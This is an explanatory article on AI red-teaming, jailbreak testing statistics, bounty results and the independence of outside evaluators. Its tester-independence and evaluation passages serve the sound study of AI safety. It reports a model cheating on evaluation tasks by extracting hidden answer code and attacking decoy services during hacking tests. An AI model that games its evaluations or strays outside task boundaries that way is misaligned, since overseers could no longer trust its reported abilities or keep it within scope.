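# Internal and third-party red-teaming of AI models, and recertification

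## Who tests an AI model, and at what point before release

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking or provoking it to find behaviour that its developer wants to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack or leaking a user's private data. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, red-team their own models before release. Outside testers, who have different incentives, skills and access, repeat part of this work. Companies also keep changing a model after release, so some of the tests have to be repeated. Recertification is this repeat testing, done on a schedule or after a large change to keep an earlier approval valid.

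### Red-teaming, benchmarks, audits and penetration tests

The practice takes its name from security. In its glossary, NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack on an organisation, under realistic conditions, that shows how well the organisation can defend itself. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more loosely, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), used the same wording and added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do the work.

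Sources only partly agree on what "red-teaming" means. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude a company's tests of its own model. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), uses the term for stress tests of particular safeguards and has a separate name for specialists who try a model on tasks from their own field. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) were similarly split. Staff at outside testing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk-management specialist saw the job as keeping harmful content from appearing at all. The broad sense, any hostile probing by insiders or outsiders, is the most useful for comparing kinds of tester.

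A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so their scores can be compared. A red-teamer instead reads each answer and changes the next question in response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a model released on 3 September 2026, reports both kinds of test. In one, OpenAI gave the model a fixed list of hostile prompts about biology, violence and hacking and counted its refusals. In the other, automated attackers could adapt their approach to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's allowed attempts.

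*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation has made red-teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking, because a program that runs thousands of attacks and reports a success rate looks a lot like a benchmark. Red-team findings can also become benchmark items, as when a prompt discovered this year is added to the fixed list of tests that next year's model has to pass.

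An audit checks something against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit may examine the company more than the model, such as how the company guards its data or decides whether to release a model. A red team, by contrast, can do useful work without any criteria. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast described exploratory evaluation as giving an expert a system and seeing "what they can do in 10 hours".

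AI red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's consent. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing*, testers mimic real attackers, often on live systems with the tools attackers use, and look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. AI red-teaming takes a similar approach but has no settled procedure. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, who worked as a penetration tester before he turned to machine learning, compared the two. Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, but Carlini's own process for flaws in AI models was to write a paper and post it.

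How deep the difference goes is disputed. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, argued at the same workshop that AI systems are harder to test than software because they behave probabilistically and their harms are hard to pin down. Spring and Bawa answer that ordinary software has always been unpredictable too, and that AI testing belongs within the methods engineers have used for four decades. They are probably right about method, but their argument does less to settle what counts as a flaw. Anyone would call it a failure if an intruder gained full control of a server, but whether a paragraph of chemistry is a failure or ordinary help can depend on who asked for it.

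### From training to users

Training sets a model's weights, the large collection of numbers that determines its output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and a developer saves many of them. Safety training comes late in the process and teaches the model, largely by example, which requests to refuse and how to behave when it acts on its own.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how testing fits around these steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of the training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI hardened its training infrastructure before continuing. Astra then had to get through what OpenAI calls a blocking evaluation before the company's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. A period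 of restricted internal use followed. The developer's employees are therefore the first people exposed to a new model, weeks or months before any customer.

Before launch, engineers assemble the product in staging, a test environment built to resemble the production system that the public will use. Besides the model's weights, the production system includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters, tools such as web search, and the software that serves it all.

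Some of these parts are safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several for Astra's predecessor. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, smaller programs that sort content into safe and unsafe, monitor the larger models' internal activity and can stop an answer midway. Other software scans certain conversations as they happen, and separate systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

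A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Many published jailbreak scores, including those in the cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, come from tests of the model alone, without the outer layers of the production system.

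Developers often release a model in stages. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The card for the wider launch followed thirteen days later. With Astra, OpenAI planned to give a few testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities before other defenders.

By 29 September, 26 days after launch, OpenAI had added six entries to the change log of Astra's system card. One corrected a health test that the company had misconfigured. Another added dots, a new product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. People were already using dots by then, though it had not existed at launch.

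Internal testers work at all of these stages, and only they are routinely involved in the earliest. Commissioned outsiders usually join in the last months before release, though the starting point varies. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI brought in more than 100 outside red-teamers between early March and late June. Ten of them started on early checkpoints, and testers used the full iPhone app only in the last of four phases. OpenAI reports that since GPT-4 it has also given early checkpoints to specialist organisations, in some cases with fewer safeguards so that they could test the model's underlying capabilities.

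Testers with no tie to the developer mostly work after release, because they need an invitation to test a model before then. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 211 of the 248 post-release sources that evaluated models for social impacts came entirely from third parties, and 17 came entirely from the developers. These proportions are only a rough guide, since they cover one family of harms and are based on the number of documents, not the amount of effort. Developers also keep testing after release. OpenAI, for example, said it would run automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use, and would reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks.

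### Three kinds of tester

An internal tester works for the company that built the model. A commissioned tester is an outsider whom the developer selects and who works on its terms, paid or unpaid. A third-party tester is an outsider who does not depend on the developer for pay, permission to publish or the choice of questions. Researchers also call these first-, second- and third-party testers, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) treats them as a spectrum of independence. Few real testers fully meet the third definition, and companies use the term loosely. OpenAI, for example, applies "third party" to organisations that it pays and whose publications it approves.

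Each kind of tester has advantages the others lack. Internal teams have the deepest access and know the system best. But Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and doubted that any company's testers speak all of them fluently. Different parties can also pay the testers, choose the questions and control publication, so four common cases are hard to classify.

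A paid contractor under a confidentiality agreement is a commissioned tester, towards the internal end of the scale. OpenAI, which has published excerpts from its contracts, offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In one contract excerpt, "confidential information" includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the publicly available version of the model. The restrictions are therefore strictest before release, when a bad finding could still change the decision to release the model.

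A government institute with early access to models is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs near the middle in independence, because it is publicly funded and no developer can close it by cancelling a contract, but it depends on developers for access. Longpre puts it in the second-party group, with OpenAI's own network of hired red-teamers. That seems right for testing before release, since the developer decides whether the institute gets the model, which version it gets and how early. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have used such access to identify problems that developers fixed before launch. With GPT-5.5 in April 2026, however, OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government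 evals* (2026).

Rival laboratories can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A rival needs no fee and has skill and computing power that hardly any other outsider has. However, it gains if its competitor looks careless, and in a reciprocal arrangement it also has a reason to go easy, because the competitor will be writing about the rival's models. Readers cannot tell which motive prevailed. A rival does quite well on the scale, which measures dependence on the developer, but it is still not disinterested. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be free of commercial influence altogether.

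An academic who buys an ordinary subscription and attacks the public product comes closest to a true third party, because she picks the questions and nobody at the company reads her draft. She still depends on the developer a little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research in good faith. She tests the system that people use, but she sees only what a customer sees, which is too little for many rigorous audits.

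Across these cases, testers who are more independent tend to have less access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges, which might weaken that tradeoff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

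### What a test report has to state

A reader can evaluate a test only if the report states which system the testers examined, who they were, how much time and access they had, and what would have counted as failure. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards often omit the method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

A report by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, discloses more about the testing than most. METR names the two versions it tested, the final checkpoint and one it calls "railfree", and describes its access, which included the model's raw written reasoning. It also discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and it warns readers not to take the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". The one gap is that METR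 does not give the length of the evaluation in days.

METR's result also depended heavily on how it defined failure. The organisation measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a very large margin of error. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

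The public, ministers and corporate customers would like a tester to tell them that a product is safe to release. UK AISI has said that the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify that. Financial auditors face a similar problem, called the expectations gap, in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but the auditor has promised much less.

A test shows only what particular people found with the means and time they had. For example, OpenAI's own staff planted two decoy services around some extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and that a test with two decoys in unusually difficult challenges gives little evidence about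 other kinds of work.

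## What a time-limited test can and cannot show

If a red-team tester gets a model to do something its developer wants to prevent, the weakness exists, however long the search took. If nobody succeeds within the time limit, the developer learns only that these testers failed with these methods in that time. The model may have no such weakness, or the testers might have found one with more time.

Even a reported success needs checking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report that at first looked like a complete break of the filters Anthropic was testing. In fact, an installation mistake had let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user after a filter flagged the answer. The flaw was real, but it was in the surrounding software. In another case, reported by Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's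 Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions, but only 49 and 32.3 percent under two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the answer. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore get a much weaker assistant, although the gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that a longer search could find a less damaging method.

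A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds some, but simple probability can put an upper limit on the failure rate it could have missed. The calculation depends on whether failures occur at random in ordinary use or attackers search for them.

### Failures that turn up at random

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester sends it n independent requests from the same mix that users send. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set that chance to 5 percent and take logarithms:

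(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a tester would see n clean trials in a row less than one time in twenty.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. At that rate, a product that handles ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. That is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to distinguish the two. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure.

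Real tests usually justify a weaker conclusion than the formula gives. Three thousand rewordings of thirty prompts provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. If the automatic grader detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Testers may also write requests unlike those of real users, and the limit then applies only to the testers' mix of requests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

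The rule of three uses only the fact that each request did not fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from a small test by measuring how close each request came to failing. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 will sometimes work. A test that tries each request once would probably record that request as safe. Jones and colleagues define a request's *elicitation probability* as the share of answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour.

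Most of the danger lies in the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and larger samples contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise fairly regularly with sample size. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises, and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests with higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect the highest scores to fall on a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to the size of the real deployment.

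In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the probability that the worst request works by about the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst request in 100 works one time in a million (10^−6) and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will work about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester who had sent 1,000 requests once each would very likely have seen none of them work.

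To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the remaining requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Overestimating is the safer error, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether to release a model.

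For most of these figures, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, which is closer to what an attacker wants. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

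Researchers also forecast the chance that at least one request in a whole deployment produces a harmful answer. This can be high even when no single request looks dangerous. If 100,000 independent requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

These experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while popular models handle billions of requests. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue beyond that, but checking would be expensive. They also assumed that requests in the test and in use come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt. The second assumption is reasonable for ordinary users who stumble on a fault, but it fails for an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal.

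### Attackers who search

For attackers of that kind, hours of effort are a better unit than requests. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), and setting this to 5 percent gives r ≈ 3/T. If testers work for 120 hours and find nothing, the true rate could still be 3/120, or one jailbreak every 40 hours. At that rate, attackers who work for 1,000 hours after release could find about 25. Some of these would be duplicates, and a developer monitoring for jailbreaks would fix the first ones before attackers found the rest.

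Suppose the true rate is well below that limit, at one find per 400 hours. Testers would miss the weakness in a 120-hour test about 74 percent of the time, but attackers who later spent 1,000 hours would find it about 92 percent of the time. Outsiders who find what an internal team missed may simply have spent more hours.

A constant rate is a crude assumption. Skilled attackers find more flaws per hour than beginners, and people improve as they learn how a system responds. Once someone posts a working method, everyone else's search time drops to almost nothing. Software can also run attacks without stopping. The formula treats 100 people working for one hour each the same as one person working for 100 hours, but those are very different tests of a hard target.

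### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic has published enough data to compare this arithmetic with real searches. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters on a model's inputs and outputs, trained on artificial examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a weapon.

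For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part over two months. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six.

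Anthropic's headline figure for this effort is "over 3,000" hours. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs and testers' self-reported hours, and they warn that it may be too high. Nobody broke the prototype, but it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it in that form.

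A public challenge followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline universal.

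The challenge result is compatible with the earlier bounty, which produced no finds in 4,720 hours. That record is consistent with a rate as high as about one find per 1,600 hours, and at that rate another 3,700 hours would produce about two. The challenge produced one, or two counting the borderline case. The comparison is rough because the filters and questions had changed.

The timing of the successes fits a constant rate less well. If participants had spread their effort evenly over the week and succeeded at a steady rate, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1 percent. Learning is a likely explanation, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may be another.

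The challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The grader also made mistakes. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of submissions. That error is small for a contest, but it is larger than the 0.1 percent failure rate that 3,000 clean trials can rule out.

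Cunningham and colleagues later tested four versions of the filters with a similar bounty. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it got them to all eight.

| Version of the filters | Attack attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
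| Last generation (separate input and output filters) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage (cheap filter first, better one if needed) | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The last-generation version follows the 2025 design, and this time bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks in it. One reason may be that Cunningham and colleagues had set it to refuse only about 0.1 percent of a sample of ordinary conversations, which made it far more permissive than the prototype. A result for strict filters may not hold for looser ones.

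The figures improve from top to bottom, but the counts are small. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk finds on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The production version is probably stronger, given its design, but the count alone is modest evidence of that.

Only one tester found a high-risk weakness in the production version, and did so in 30 hours, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. A developer could truthfully cite either number as the effort behind one find. But the larger number reflects average performance across the testers, and a developer should worry about the person who needed only 30 hours.

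Total hours can also hide how deeply each tester searched. The 4,720 hours in the first bounty come to about 26 per active tester, while the only universal jailbreak of the whole-exchange filter took its finder 100 hours. If most testers stop after a few days, a large group could log many hours in total without ever finding a weakness like that.

The testers' skill and use of automation also mattered. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, which Cunningham and colleagues say took substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have wrongly concluded that this version had no universal jailbreaks.

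### Hours to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort more directly, by timing how long its own experts take to jailbreak a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to one system. The other took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

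The apparent progress is uncertain because a single timing is weak evidence about the average. If finds arrive at a constant rate, a first success after 7 hours is compatible with an average from a little over 2 hours to more than 130. The 10-minute and 7-hour figures also measure different things, because the expert who took 10 minutes had an existing method to borrow. That attempt would have taken longer without a published method, and publishing the new jailbreak would reduce the 7 hours to minutes.

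The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer whose testers find no biological misuse jailbreak in a week has shown little about the model's resistance to misuse for fraud or hacking.

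More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, and the scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. It attributes the gains in resistance mainly to companies' work on their defences. A developer therefore can't skip the search for weaknesses in a new model just because it is more capable than the last one.

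Expert hours may also be getting less useful as a measure of how difficult a system is to attack. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such tools, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and the number of attempts a developer allows than on expert time.

### How long developers allow

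In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that, by their account, the tests had also become less thorough, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change reckless.

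When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. A framework can describe which tests a company will run and who judges them, but the dispute was about how much time people had to run the tests.

Calendar time is an imprecise measure of testing effort. Anthropic's public challenge drew about 3,700 hours of testing in one week, nearly as many as its bounty had drawn in two months. A company with many testers or a lot of computing power can do more in five days than a small team can in three months. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured its testing in GPU hours and METR did not say how many days its testing took, so readers cannot compare the two efforts.

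Adding testers does not fully make up for a shorter test. Anthropic's public challenge had hundreds of participants, but none fully succeeded until the sixth day. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have reported that a large public test produced no complete success. Some of the work in a hard attack has to happen in sequence, because the attacker tries something, works out why it failed and builds on the answer. This is a good argument for minimum testing periods, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses, even for companies that can afford many testers.

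### Why short tests understate capability

Besides testing whether safeguards can be bypassed, developers test what a model can do without them, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A short test can underestimate these abilities because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, and that effort takes time.

Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in steps. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure around one model. Success on its hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13 percent as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25 percent success rate.

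Outside developers keep improving scaffolds after a model is released. On a well-known set of software engineering problems, their best scaffolds raised average success in late 2024 by almost 40 percent over the best models in a minimal scaffold. The institute's later tests suggest that this gap is narrowing, but it cannot tell whether the trend will last. A developer that tests a new model for a few days with a basic scaffold therefore tests a weaker system than its customers may have a few months later.

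Token limits have a similar effect. For one series of hacking tests, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. It accepts this because recent models succeed so often without the limit that it can no longer estimate how long a task they can handle. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks more would probably still improve performance. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit can also make progress from one model to the next look slower than it is.

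In a time-limited test for dangerous abilities, a low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into the test network has shown it has the ability, but to conclude that a model lacks it, testers have to show that more time, better tools or a larger budget would not have changed the result, which is very hard to do after a one-week test.

### What short tests do well

Short tests still catch many faults. By the rule of three, a set of n trials has at least a 95 percent chance of exposing any fault that occurs in more than 3/n of trials. Three hundred requests, which a tester can send in a morning, are therefore usually enough to find a fault that affects 1 percent of requests. An afternoon of competent testing would have found the publicly known jailbreak that took the institute's expert 10 minutes. It makes sense to look for faults like these first, since ordinary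 users and casual attackers will also find them first.

Short tests also take little enough work that developers can repeat them on every new version. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked, and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Retrying a known jailbreak takes far less work than finding one, so the jailbreaks found in a long search can make later short tests more useful.

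Better planning can get more out of a small budget. In 2026 UK AISI released a tool that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer, better ones. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, only a little better than the 54 percent they would have got by always picking the model that won more often. When the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, they were right 79 percent of the time.

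Repeated testing has a limit that the constant-rate formula does not account for. Ten 12-hour tests, one on each of ten successive versions, add up to 120 hours and will catch many faults introduced by new versions. But if a jailbreak takes one skilled person 30 hours of continuous work, all ten tests may end before anyone finds it.

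## What makes a tester independent

Hours, skill and computing power limit what testers can find. Whether they report it fully and fairly also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Testers can depend on a developer in some ways and not in others, so the word "independent" means little unless readers also know who selected the testers, who pays them, who can end their access, who controls what they publish, and what ties they have to the people they review.

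### Five kinds of dependence

A developer that selects its own testers can pick lenient ones. This biases the results even if every tester is honest, because honest experts differ in how much evidence they need before they call something a serious flaw. Some developers also have a say over which individuals do the testing. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

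Payment most threatens a tester's independence when it depends on the result, and OpenAI rules out such payment for its outside assessors. A fixed fee still creates some pressure, since the tester usually hopes for another contract. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Transluce is also not accepting payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks.

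A developer has power even over unpaid testers because it controls their access to its models. It can decline to invite a tester back, or close the account of an academic who probes the public product.

A developer that controls which reports are published can mislead readers even when nobody writes anything false. Suppose three honest teams each have a 70 percent chance of finding and reporting a serious weakness. A developer that hires one team and has to let it publish gets a clean report 30 percent of the time. If the developer hires all three and can choose which report appears, it will have at least one clean report to publish about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³).

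A tester's personal and career ties to an AI company include shares in it, a former job there, hopes of a future one, and friendship with or marriage to its employees. Outsiders can rarely check these ties, so readers rely on what testers disclose. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

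| | Internal tester | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Academic with a subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The academic |
| Money | Salary, often shares | No payment, but free tokens | No payment, but free computing | A grant or university salary |
| Who can end access | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
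| Who controls publication | The developer | METR, after redactions | Transluce, after redactions, and for released models only | The academic |
| Personal ties | Colleagues and career | Strong social ties for some staff | OpenAI screens for conflicts | Vary from person to person |

The developer can end the tester's access in all four cases. A law could prevent this, as it prevents banks from shutting out their examiners, but a contract between a developer and a tester it has invited can only limit that power.

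Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team at Anthropic easily meets the equity condition. Whether it meets the operational condition is less clear, because the team works in Anthropic's offices and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), uses equipment Anthropic supplies.

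### Why outsiders might deserve more trust

The usual argument for independent testing runs as follows:

1. Developers gain from releasing a model.
2. People who gain from a result tend to favour it.
3. Outsiders gain less from the release than the developer does.
4. So outsiders' reports on whether the model is safe deserve more trust.

Developers gain from releasing a model, but they also lose if it causes a scandal. An engineer who expects to be blamed for a failure has a strong reason to look for it beforehand. The incentive to release is strongest when the harm would fall on other people, come to light late, or be hard to trace to the model.

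Outside evaluators also depend on developers, which weakens the claim that outsiders gain less. They need access to the next model, and a handful of companies control that access. A nonprofit that no developer will admit has little to show its donors, and evaluators' staff may want to work at a developer later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is a good sign for its independence, but few auditors in other industries are possible takeover targets for the firm they assess.

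Outside testers can also have reasons to exaggerate risks. An organisation that exists to warn people about dangerous AI gains attention, and perhaps donations, when it finds a dangerous model. This bias may partly offset the wish to stay on good terms with developers, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out exactly.

The argument therefore supports trusting an outsider's report more only to the extent that its author really has less at stake, and only if the author also had the skill and access to find the problem.

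### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence on these incentives comes from environmental auditing in Gujarat, India. Certain industrial plants there must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

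They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new system. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. In the new system, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fee fixed in advance.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
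- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Re-checks found that 59 percent did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up passing figures.

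Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary among plants), and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time but reported more truthfully only under the new one. Their skill and character were the same in both, so the difference must have come from the terms of the job. For AI, this suggests that a tester's good reputation is a poor substitute for good terms. Even testers who are generally careful and honest may give a client the benefit of the doubt when that client decides whether to hire them again.

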